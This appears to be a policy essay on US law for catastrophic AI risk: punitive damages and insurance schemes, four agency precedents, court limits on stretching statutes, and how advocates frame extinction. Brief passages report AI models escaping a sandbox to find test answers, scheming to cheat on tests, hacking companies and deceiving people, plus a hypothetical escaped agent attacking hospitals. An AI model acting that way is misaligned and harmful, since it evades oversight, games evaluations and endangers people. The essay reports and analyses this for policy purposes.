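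In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argued that when a model causes limited harm in a way that could easily have been an uninsurable catastrophe, courts should make the developer pay for that risk through punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. In a later commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, he agreed that existing tort law doesn't deter very large harms well enough, but rejected the view that tort law can't do so. He again argued that the law falls short, this time on rogue agents, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (October 2026).

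In simplified form, the damages would be

D = (q × L) ÷ p

where q is the yearly chance of the uninsurable disaster, L is its cost, and p is the yearly chance of a smaller case that reveals the same danger. Suppose q is one in 10,000 and L is $10 trillion, so the expected loss is $1 billion a year. If a smaller case has a 10% chance of happening each year, the damages should be $10 billion. The developer then expects to pay $1 billion a year, matching the risk it creates.

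If the smaller cases have only a 1% chance of happening, the damages rise to $100 billion and the company with $20 billion can't pay. The method works only if warnings are fairly common. Insurance could help, but some states, including California and New York, don't let companies insure against punitive damages.

The Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be lawful. If the hospitals lost $50 million, the limit would be around $450 million, not $10 billion. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the case. A federal statute that set out the formula would address one of the Court's concerns by giving companies fair notice, but the Court might still strike it down.

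A developer that faced $10 billion in damages for a small break-in would have a strong reason to hide it. Concealment is a bigger problem for loss of control, since the developer may hold the only evidence. Congress could reduce the damages for companies that report promptly and fully.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Cristian Trout proposed that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers a fee in advance, based on the danger their models pose. Experts, including the developers' own, would estimate the risk in surveys designed to reward honest answers, and the fees would help fund safety research. The government might be unable to compensate anyone after the worst disasters, but the fee would still influence developers beforehand. In the earlier example, taking the precaution would cut the company's annual fee for the whole $100 billion risk from $1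 billion to $500 million, so the company would take it.

The fee works the same way for both risks and doesn't require anyone to prove fault. But it depends on the same uncertain estimate of probability that a licensing examiner would have to make. Averaging the experts' estimates doesn't make the result right, and experts who work for developers know that a lower estimate would save their employer money.

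Politicians would also face pressure to keep the fee low. The National Flood Insurance Program owes the Treasury more than $20 billion, partly because Congress kept premiums below what the risk warranted for decades. The low premiums also encouraged people to build and stay in places that flood.

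## Have agencies created after one disaster coped with different ones?

A law written after an AI-assisted attack could be the only law in place when a model escapes. Four American institutions have had to deal with hazards their founders weren't thinking about.

| Institution | Founding event | Later hazard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety review of new drugs, 1938 | A poisonous medicine, 1937 | Thalidomide, which harmed unborn children | Kept off the market, but not out of trials |
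| The federal disaster agency's move to Homeland Security, 2003 | Terrorist attacks of 2001 | Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | Failed badly |
| Emergency authorisation of medicines, 2003–04 | Terrorist attacks of 2001 | COVID-19 | Vaccines in use months before full approval |
| Aviation's confidential reporting system, 1976 | Crash of TWA Flight 514, 1974 | Drones and laser pointers, among others | Collects warnings, but can't order anyone to act |

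### The drug law that stopped thalidomide

In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved sulfanilamide, an effective drug against infections, in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The law didn't require toxicity tests, and the company tested only the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell. More than 100 people died. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because the label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. The agency would have had no legal grounds to seize it if the company had called it a "solution".

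A bill to replace the old drug law was already before Congress. Cavers, in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, counts five years and one day between the bill's first version and the last legislative step. According to the FDA's history, the deaths led Congress to pass the bill and reshaped the section on drugs.

Under the new section, as Congress passed it, nobody could sell a new drug without first filing an application with reports of tests on whether it was "safe for use". The section didn't mention antifreeze or any other solvent. Officials had to refuse the application if the tests were inadequate, if the results didn't show that the drug was safe, or if they had "insufficient information" to decide. But if officials did nothing for 60 days, the applicant could start selling the drug.

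Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, in September 1960. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the month before, because a sleeping pill seemed easy to review. In an oral history for the FDA, Kelsey recalled that many of the company's clinical reports were more like testimonials than scientific studies. She kept finding the application incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60-day review period. Early in 1961 she read a doctor's letter reporting nerve damage in adults who took the drug, which led her to ask whether it was safe in pregnancy. The company had studied its use only in late pregnancy. News of deformed babies arrived from Germany that November, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962.

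Kelsey objected to thalidomide because there was "no evidence that it was safe", and she described her objections as largely theoretical. She hadn't predicted missing limbs. If the law had required her to prove a specific danger, the drug would probably have gone on sale in the United States. Bren (2001) puts the worldwide toll at more than 10,000 children, 17 of them born in the United States.

However, the law had a serious gap because it restricted sales but gave the FDA little control over trials. Richardson-Merrell had sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors on an "investigational" basis, and nearly 20,000 patients took them, including several hundred pregnant women. The FDA learned how widely the drug had been distributed only after the company withdrew its application. Congress tightened control of trials in 1962. An AI law that applies only when a company releases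 a model would have much the same gap.

Luck helped as well, since the same law might have failed with a different reviewer. The agency had about a dozen doctors reviewing drugs, some of them part-time. Kelsey had a doctorate in pharmacology as well as a medical degree, and had studied how quinine affected rabbit embryos. She also understood that the 60 days had run out unnoticed once before.

### FEMA and Hurricane Katrina

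The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates the federal response to disasters, was independent until 2003. Congress then made it part of the new Department of Homeland Security, created in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. A government commission had already recommended a similar merger in February 2001, as the Heritage Foundation points out. FEMA was still legally responsible for responding to disasters of every kind, but the merger changed where the money went and who did the planning.

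Hurricane Katrina hit the Gulf Coast in August 2005, flooded most of New Orleans and killed more than 1,000 people. *A Failure of Initiative*, the report of a House select committee, contains evidence both for and against the claim that a focus on terrorism had weakened preparation for everything else.

New Orleans' director of homeland security had asked for federal money to buy cheap flat-bottomed boats for police and firefighters to use in flood rescues. The department refused, under grant rules closely tied to weapons of mass destruction. Alabama took part in about 50 disaster exercises a year, and officials there said federal funding rules meant nearly all had to involve terrorism. FEMA also lost most of its preparedness work to other offices. Its national response teams lost their funding after 2002 and stopped training together.

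However, Congress's audit office found that 30 of the 36 essential capabilities in the Department of Homeland Security's plans applied to both terrorist attacks and other disasters. In the 2004 budget year, federal grants paid for more than $1 billion of equipment that could be used for both, most of it for communications. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, complained of budget cuts, but the department answered that much of the money had moved with functions transferred elsewhere. Hurricane Katrina was also enormous, and FEMA had only about 2,500 positions. About 500 of those were vacant, partly because experienced staff had reached retirement age.

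The critics have the stronger argument. The audit office's count shows that most skills could transfer, but it doesn't show that anybody had practised them for a flood, and flood rescuers need boats as well as new radios. Several of the warnings also came before the storm, so they weren't excuses made afterwards. In April 2005 the president of the state emergency managers' association predicted that FEMA would eventually fail in a hurricane season like the previous year's. But the merger, the loss of staff and the size of the storm all mattered, and nobody can say how much better an independent FEMA would have done.

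Emergency managers generally favour all-hazards planning. They prepare for the tasks most disasters share, such as evacuation, shelter and communications, and then add special plans for particular dangers. A congressional committee report found that grant programmes had inadvertently split one such system into two, one for terrorism and one for other disasters, while the government spent more than $15 billion on first responders.

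Congress tried to reverse this with the *Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act* (2006), which gave FEMA the primary mission of protecting the country from "all hazards", including both natural disasters and terrorism. Seven of the nine reform bills introduced by April 2006 would have made FEMA independent again, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). Congress instead kept it in the department as a distinct entity whose head reports directly to the Secretary. The Act also returned many preparedness functions to FEMA and set qualifications for its leaders.

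An AI agency could plan the same way. Secure weights, good logs, limits on AI agents' permissions and a working shutdown procedure are useful in most emergencies, but the agency would also need separate specialists for nerve agents and deceptive models. CAISI could repeat FEMA's mistake without any change in the law if it devoted most of its staff and money to the hacking and weapons risks named in its mandate.

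### Bioterrorism powers and COVID-19

After the attacks of 2001, including the anthrax letters, Congress passed a bioterrorism law in 2002 and the Project BioShield Act in 2004. BioShield was mainly meant to obtain treatments for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* (2012) lists a guaranteed federal market for these treatments first among the act's three main powers. Another was emergency use authorisation, which lets the FDA allow an unapproved medicine in an emergency. Congress had created this power for military emergencies in 2003, and BioShield extended it to civilian ones. Marginal Revolution's *The Most Important Act of the Last Two Decades?* (2021) notes that few people thought the act was a big deal at the time.

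The Act's title refers to agents "that may be used in a terrorist attack", but the authorisation power wasn't limited to terrorism. The health secretary could use it in a public health emergency that threatened national security and involved a biological agent, which could be a natural virus. In 2013 Congress broadened the power further, so that the secretary could act when there was a significant potential for an emergency, according to ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Determinations to Support an Emergency Use Authorization*.

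For about nine months, the country relied mainly on three COVID-19 vaccines authorised for emergency use to fight the pandemic (Casciotti, 2022, *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act's Emergency Use Authorization*). Of the four precedents, this one is closest to the AI problem, because the cause changed from a deliberate attack to something nobody had planned. The vaccines worked the same way whatever had started the outbreak.

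The law only partly explains why vaccines were authorised quickly. Britain also authorised them quickly, under its own procedure, and the FDA might have found another route. A drawback of the law is that it requires less evidence than ordinary approval, as Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) stress in *Assessing COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations*. The FDA used the same power in March 2020 to authorise hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had promoted, and withdrew the authorisation in June after concluding that the drug was unlikely to work.

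The broad authority in the 2002 law was less useful when hospitals urgently needed masks in 2020. The law gave the national stockpile of medical supplies a firm legal basis, but the stockpile was short of masks because the government hadn't replaced most of those it used in the 2009 flu pandemic.

### Aviation's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Dulles Airport and hit a Virginia mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Investigators found that a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance several weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told their company, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, but the warning never reached TWA.

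The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a safety reporting programme in 1975, and NASA began running it in April 1976. NASA's newsletter for the programme, *CALLBACK*, lists the programme's four principles as voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent. The two agencies made an agreement and the FAA paid, so Congress didn't need to pass a special statute. NASA has no power to punish pilots, so they have less reason to fear reporting their mistakes to it. The FAA also waives penalties for many accidental violations that pilots report within 10 days.

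The system accepts reports about more than misunderstood clearances. Pilots have since used it to report drones and laser pointers, which weren't a concern in 1976. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) found that reports had grown from about 3,000 to 32,000 a year. Reporting is voluntary, so the increase may reflect more pilots trusting the system rather than flying becoming more dangerous. The system can spread a warning, but airlines and the FAA still have to act on it.

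A reporting system like aviation's would suit loss of control better than misuse. An engineer who mistakenly gave an AI agent too much access might report it in return for leniency, but a terrorist wouldn't report their own plot, and the aviation system doesn't protect people who report their own crimes. Other people could still report an attacker, just as pilots report lasers pointed at them.

### What made the difference

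General wording mattered most where an agency had to use legal force. "Safe for use" covered harm to a fetus as well as a poisonous solvent, and "biological agent" covered a natural virus. FRONTIER's definition of catastrophic risk is narrower and covers only three kinds of conduct by a model. Congress could add a fourth clause for any other conduct that creates a risk of harm on the same scale, so that officials wouldn't have to fit an unforeseen danger into the existing three.

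An agency needs the right staff as well as a broad legal mandate. FEMA was legally responsible for hurricanes but lacked trained teams. At the FDA, Kelsey had few colleagues but the right training, and the whole thalidomide application ran to about four volumes, so a small staff could read it. An AI agency couldn't count on its work being so manageable. It would need people who understand weapons and people who can recognise when a model is misbehaving. Its budget would also have to protect funding for work on both dangers, so that staff don't spend all their time on the more politically urgent one.

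Officials also need some discretion over what evidence to ask for. Kelsey could ask about pregnancy even though the statute didn't mention it. The evaluation in the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of 2024 would not have let officials ask about loss of control in the same way. Officials can use discretion badly, as they did with hydroxychloroquine, so an AI law should make them publish their reasons once any urgent security concern has passed.

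### When courts refuse to stretch a statute

Agencies can't always make up for a narrow law by interpreting it broadly. The 1938 drug law had worked well against thalidomide, but the FDA couldn't use it to regulate tobacco. The law's definition of a drug includes products intended to affect "the structure or any function of the body", and in 1996 the FDA argued that this covered nicotine. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000). The FDA had said for decades that it lacked this power, and Congress had passed several separate laws on tobacco. The drug law would also have forced the agency to ban cigarettes as unsafe, which Congress plainly hadn't intended. The FDA got authority over tobacco only when Congress passed a new law in 2009.

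The Supreme Court went further in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency base limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had interpreted "system" to include moving electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables. The Court held that, under the major questions doctrine, an agency claiming a power of such economic and political significance needs "clear congressional authorization".

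In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overturned *Chevron* deference, a 40-year-old rule under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. Judges must now find the best reading themselves, and the Court said that unclear wording doesn't necessarily mean Congress wanted the agency to decide. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion. When it does, courts check that the agency has stayed within its authority and reasoned properly, as the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* explains. The decision left open how strictly they will do this, as Mulvey and Pepson point out in *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (2026), published by an advocacy foundation.

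Under these cases, an old law can still apply to a new danger. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Court held that greenhouse gases fit the Clean Air Act's broad definition of an air pollutant, though few legislators had been thinking about climate change when they wrote it. The agency later lost over how it tried to regulate those gases. Similarly, during the pandemic, emergency authorisation rested on a power Congress had clearly granted, but the Court blocked a national ban on evictions and a rule requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated or tested, because it found no clear authority for either in older health and safety laws.

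Suppose Congress passes a law to stop people from using AI to make biological or nuclear weapons, and the law never mentions loss of control. A company's AI agent then escapes and attacks several hospitals. The agency enforcing the law orders every large developer to disconnect its internal agents from the internet. The companies would argue that the law doesn't apply, because no person had misused a model and no such weapon was involved. The agency would probably lose, since a judge would not have to defer to its reading of the law and might add that an order costing the industry billions of dollars needs clear authority.

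The agency would have a much better chance in court if the law told it to take "appropriate" measures to prevent frontier models from causing mass casualties. Those words plainly cover an attack by an escaped AI agent, and *Loper Bright* gives "appropriate" as an example of a term that leaves an agency some flexibility. But a court might still rule against the agency if it relied on that one word to halt AI research across the industry. Legislators who want officials to have a drastic power, such as control over internal use, should name that power in the law as well as the danger it is meant to address.

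In *West Virginia*, the Court counted it against the agency that Congress had repeatedly declined to pass a similar scheme. If sponsors deleted a loss-of-control clause to win votes, developers could later cite the deletion as evidence that the law doesn't cover loss of control. An agency could still publish voluntary guidance and collect voluntary reports, because neither would force anyone to act.

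### How much four cases can show

These four cases are too few to show how often such institutions succeed. Even if they were a random sample and the aviation system counted as a full success, three successes out of four would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%, at 95% confidence. The cases also weren't chosen at random. People remember thalidomide because the FDA stopped it, and an agency that missed a new hazard may have left few records of the failure.

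Looking only at laws that followed disasters adds another bias. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) describes how scholars commonly explain new regulation as a response to crisis or scandal. That explanation leaves out disasters that produced no law and laws that passed without a disaster. Choosing different laws to compare would also have changed the results. Price-Anderson, the nuclear insurance law, covers both sabotage and accidents, while the 2001 authorisation of military force shows how far presidents can stretch broad wording.

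These cases show that an institution founded after one disaster can handle a different one, though FEMA's case shows that a broad legal mission is not enough. They are weaker evidence of how much an institution's work can change, because the new hazards called for much the same work as the old ones. The FDA was still reviewing a medicine, and FEMA was still supposed to rescue people. An AI agency with power only over customers and releases would face a larger change if a model escaped before release, because neither power would apply.

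## How have safety advocates presented their proposals?

Campaigners who want a law to cover escaped models differ in how openly they say so. Many start with weapons and cyberattacks, because officials already accept that those are dangerous. Others talk about public safety, transparency or national security, terms that could cover either misuse or loss of control. A smaller group tells politicians directly that people may lose control of AI and that humanity may not survive.

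### The reasons for each approach

Weapons are the easiest place to start because governments already have agencies, budgets and treaties for pathogens and nuclear material. Supporters also don't need to share any particular view of AI, as with June's open letter on DNA screening.

Some advocates mention loss of control without dwelling on it. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus and hath discuss 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus held in May and June 2023 while working at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy group. Orpheus spoke of "global security risks" and listed loss of control among other threats. Many staffers found extinction plausible, and Orpheus would now emphasise loss of control more. But Orpheus thought some Washington advocates would lose influence if they were completely direct.

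Neutral wording helps build coalitions. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a declaration whose priorities included "Keeping Humans In Charge" and "Accountability for AI companies". Labour unions and a conservative think tank signed it. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute boasted that the issue had united Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders. These allies don't necessarily share the safety movement's worst fears. A union worried about layoffs and a researcher worried about escaped agents can both support keeping humans in charge, but they may want different laws.

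The campaign group ControlAI chose to name extinction in its British campaign statement, which cites experts on "the risk of extinction from AI" and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Staffers and MPs warned that nobody would sign a text containing that word, but García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that more than 100 British parliamentarians had signed by February 2026. She kept the word because leading experts use it and she didn't want to alter their message. She also warns colleagues against changing the message for each party, telling them, "Don't make arguments others can't repeat."

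MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* calls much of the policy world's communication cowardly. Its author, Nate Soares, argues that advocates who seem ashamed of a belief invite listeners to dismiss it. He describes a dinner at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iranians build nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping everyone out was a much bigger worry, and that the process could start within three years. This is one anecdote from an author promoting a book, but it shows how an advocate can underestimate a listener.

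### From the extinction statement to SB 53

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Leading scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. The wording left open what would cause the extinction, so people who feared engineered plagues and people who feared runaway AI could both sign it.

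A year later, CAIS's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047 in California. The bill's findings mentioned human control of AI, but their examples of dangers were weapons of mass destruction and cyber-weapons. Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. After Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, a friend of Soares who had helped write it thought it had been slightly too controversial and might have become law if it had been weaker. Soares drew the opposite lesson. He pointed out that Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance talked about AI regulation as a handicap in the race with China or a gift to big technology companies, and he took this to mean that politicians had never understood the bill to be about extinction. He added that "people can often tell when you're being fishy", and that a bill asking for annual reports looks odd if its supporters think everyone might die.

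Soares concedes that the evidence fits both views. Newsom's stated objection doesn't settle the matter either, because it was about which models the bill covered.

SB 53 had a more neutral title, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, but its findings still listed loss of control alongside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. Newsom signed it, but nobody can tell how much the change of language helped, because the law was also much milder than SB 1047.

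### How sponsors and coalitions spoke in 2026

Early in the summer, the sponsors of the main federal bill still preferred neutral terms. When Lori Trahan released the June draft, she told Roll Call that AI threatened "our national security, our safety, and our workforce". Representative Jay Obernolte's July announcement called FRONTIER a "risk-based framework".

The language became blunter after the OpenAI break-in. Lieu (2026) opened an August article, *AI is already too powerful*, with the story of the model that left its sandbox to find a test's answers. In a joint statement on 3 September, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws cited agents that had schemed to cheat on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026).

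Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a regulator had set safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, said the bill would stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". This wording combines the fear of losing control of AI with a much older complaint about the very rich.

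In his essay of 13 September, Schiff wrote that he had been hearing about "the existential threat to humankind for years" and called recent events "science fiction come to life". He also brought up jobs, energy costs and Congress's failure to regulate social media. Two days later he posted a video, *The Race to Stop an AI From Destroying Mankind* (Schiff, 2026), about warnings from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

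The coalition letter to the Senate followed on 16 September. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations wrote that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They accused companies of not being fully open about "loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". The letter doesn't mention weapons or terrorists, and the only cybercrimes it mentions were committed by AI models. Yet its signatories include Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, which work mostly on other subjects. A broad coalition had therefore accepted explicit language about loss of control, although the word "plausibly" allowed members to sign without being sure about extinction.

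SAFE AI's sponsors took a middle course in November. In her announcement, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs mentioned the break-ins, then described a threat to "public safety, critical infrastructure, national security". Don Beyer cited recent incidents and "the growing chorus of warnings from experts". Neither mentioned extinction, although the bill they outlined is stricter than most.

It is hard to know how much of this change the campaigners caused. Schiff had heard the argument about existential risk for years, but in September he could also point to real agents that had got out of control.

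### The case against leading with extinction

Some people who take extinction seriously think it is a bad opening argument. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

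Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Those about existential risk came last overall. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced, but they haven't tested these explanations for AI.

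The method forces people to choose between messages, so the results give only a relative ranking. A message could come last and still persuade many people. Three sentences are also a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction, and one badly worded message lowered the mental health theme's results.

A British trial had a similar result. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post by a technology founder, the Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction 14. The post also compares about 300 people at a London protest against extinction risk with more than 1,800 signatures on a small-town petition against a data centre in Pennsylvania. That comparison is less convincing because signing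 a petition takes far less effort than marching.

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with everyday harms and direct public anger about them towards general safeguards. Public concern about chatbots and suicide, for example, could lead to safety testing, independent audits and whistleblower protection, all of which would also help against catastrophes. They acknowledge that legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing about the risks from an unreleased AI agent.

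In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht opposes mass campaigning of either kind. He argues that useful safety policies change too quickly for a popular movement to follow, and that angrier causes, such as hostility to technology companies, would take the movement over. He also warns that politicians discount public support they think is manufactured. He prefers small groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as Encode, which combined youth advocacy with legislation on child sexual abuse material. But Encode also signed the September letter about existential risk, so a group with a narrow base can still make the broad argument.

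### Do warnings about extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics of extinction warnings often say these warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about existential threats. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated several possible effects of AI.

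The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, they lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which pointed towards distraction but was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found no such drop.

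The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines don't make ordinary readers forget about bias or job losses. They don't show what happens in a committee that has time for only one AI hearing that year. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't settle the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

### Worried voters with other priorities

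In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 2026). In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

Other polls give much lower figures. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a survey of 3,008 registered voters from just before the summer's break-ins. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* covers a survey about technology in general.

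| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% concerned |
| YouGov | Concern that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% concerned |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% said likely |

People can be concerned about something they think is unlikely, so these results don't contradict each other. But a campaigner who quotes only the 73% makes the public sound more convinced than it is.

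Reports of the trend also conflict. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* says, citing research by the Seismic Foundation, that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach, who works at the foundation, and his colleagues describe concern as steady at around 60%.

The share of voters who treat AI as a priority may matter more to politicians. Only 6% of Jain's respondents put AI among their top two issues. Among the 27% who thought extinction likely, fewer than one in ten did. A senator could reasonably conclude that most of that group will vote on other issues.

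### What moves legislators

Public opinion may not decide the matter. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public preferences on nearly 1,800 policy questions with what the US government did, and found that average citizens' preferences had almost no effect once they accounted for those of wealthy people and organised interests. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* replies that money decides issues that get little public attention but votes decide prominent ones, and so argues for making AI more prominent. The post accepts that naming extinction has worked for ControlAI in private meetings with politicians.

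ControlAI's record is the best evidence for speaking plainly to legislators. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) reports that one in three of the lawmakers she met backed the campaign statement. She introduces the risk of extinction by showing them the 2023 statement and its signatories, because she thinks she lacks the authority to convince anyone by asserting the risk herself. The survey experiments tested short messages without a 45-minute conversation or the names of well-known signatories, which may be why warnings about extinction did so badly there and fairly well in Parliament.

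However, there was no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the same lawmakers would have signed a statement about bioweapons. Those who agreed to a meeting may also have been unusually receptive, and signing carries little political risk. A more demanding test came when 11 MPs from three parties proposed an amendment to create binding powers over catastrophic AI risk, which *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* describes as a first for the UK Parliament. The Commons had not yet considered the amendment when that assessment appeared.

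The American evidence is thinner. *The current bottleneck is political will* counts 40 current members of Congress (about 7% of the 535) who have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work), up from a handful in early 2023. Talking about a risk is easier for members than voting to regulate it. Soares reports that five of the seven national security professionals he approached strongly praised his book, but that no member of Congress who liked it in private would endorse it publicly.

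None of the experiments described here used legislators as subjects. ControlAI has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. A group with that many meetings could randomly choose which offices hear first about weapons and which about loss of control, then compare what each office later sponsors.

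## Is it legitimate to pass loss-of-control rules by arguing from misuse?

If such an experiment showed that arguments about terrorists win more votes than arguments about escaped models, campaigners would have to decide whether they could honestly use the terrorism argument to pass a rule they mainly want in order to prevent loss of control. That depends on what the bill says, how its supporters describe it, and how they reply when asked what else it could do.

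### Four ways to argue for the same power

A bill might let the Commerce Secretary restrict any frontier model, including one used only inside the company that built it. Its supporters could present it in four ways.

| Case | What the text covers | What supporters talk about |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Names both risks | Both risks |
| Lopsided | Names both risks | Mostly misuse |
| Silent | General wording, such as "catastrophic harm" | Only misuse |
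| Concealed | General wording | Only misuse, while hiding that they want the bill for loss of control |

The July version of FRONTIER is close to the open case. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers both weapons assistance and a model that evades control. In Representative Jay Obernolte's announcement, most of the six sponsors spoke neutrally, one cited an escaped model, and none mentioned weapons or terrorists. The Senate negotiators' bill could be lopsided or silent, since Ted Cruz described it in terms of biological and nuclear threats and the negotiators had published no text.

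Until someone asks, it is hard to tell whether a bill's sponsor is concealing its loss-of-control purpose or just hasn't mentioned it. Suppose a senator asks whether the Secretary could use the power to stop a company's own research agent. A sponsor who just hasn't mentioned the purpose will say yes and explain why, while one who is concealing it will say that the bill is only about terrorists.

### The objection

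A legislator who votes for a bill accepts its costs in return for some benefit. Suppose a bill would cost the industry $500 million a year, with $100 million going to guard model weights against thieves and $400 million to monitor AI agents inside the companies, which does little to stop terrorists. A senator who has heard only about terrorists can't judge whether the $400 million is worth spending. She might well decide that it is if someone told her about the risk of losing control of those agents.

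In 1795, Immanuel Kant proposed that a political action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with being made public (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Publicity*, 2005). The principle "win votes for loss-of-control rules by letting legislators think they are voting only against terrorism" seems to fail this test, because it stops working as soon as legislators hear of it.

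The American political philosopher John Rawls argued that people who want to use the power of the state should justify it by reasons that all citizens, as free and equal, could reasonably be expected to endorse. Citizens can't endorse or reject a reason they haven't been told.

Hiding the real motive could also do practical harm. If legislators discovered that the supporters of a bioweapons bill had really wanted it for something else, they would have reason to doubt the next warning about bioweapons. That would hurt biosecurity researchers who had no part in the deception.

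### The defence

People often support the same rule for different reasons, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks this is a strength of law. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how people in legal disputes agree on a result and on fairly narrow reasons for it while disagreeing about fundamental principle. Sunstein considers this a source of social stability and a way for people to show each other respect. His lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* extend the idea to democratic discussion, quoting John Stuart Mill's remark that people with different ultimate standards often agree on "secondary ends".

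Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied this to AI policy and recommended such agreements when a practical problem is urgent and people can't expect to settle their disagreement soon. In one example close to the present question, people who worry about criminals and misinformation and people who worry about the open development of far more advanced systems could both support more caution in publishing AI research that others might misuse.

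Defenders can add that almost every large bill passes this way. One senator may vote for a farm bill because of food aid and another because of crop insurance, and nobody accuses either of deceit. Congress also enacts the text of a bill rather than the speeches about it, and any member can read that text.

The agreements Sunstein describes leave reasons out, but they don't require anyone to hide or misstate them. An environmentalist and a farmer who support the same bill can each know why the other does. Stix and Maas warn that an agreement that skips the underlying dispute may break down when circumstances change, and that it may cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to prefer a different policy. They add that a carelessly drafted agreement may settle on a principle too vague to require anything. They therefore want agreements to stay close to concrete policies.

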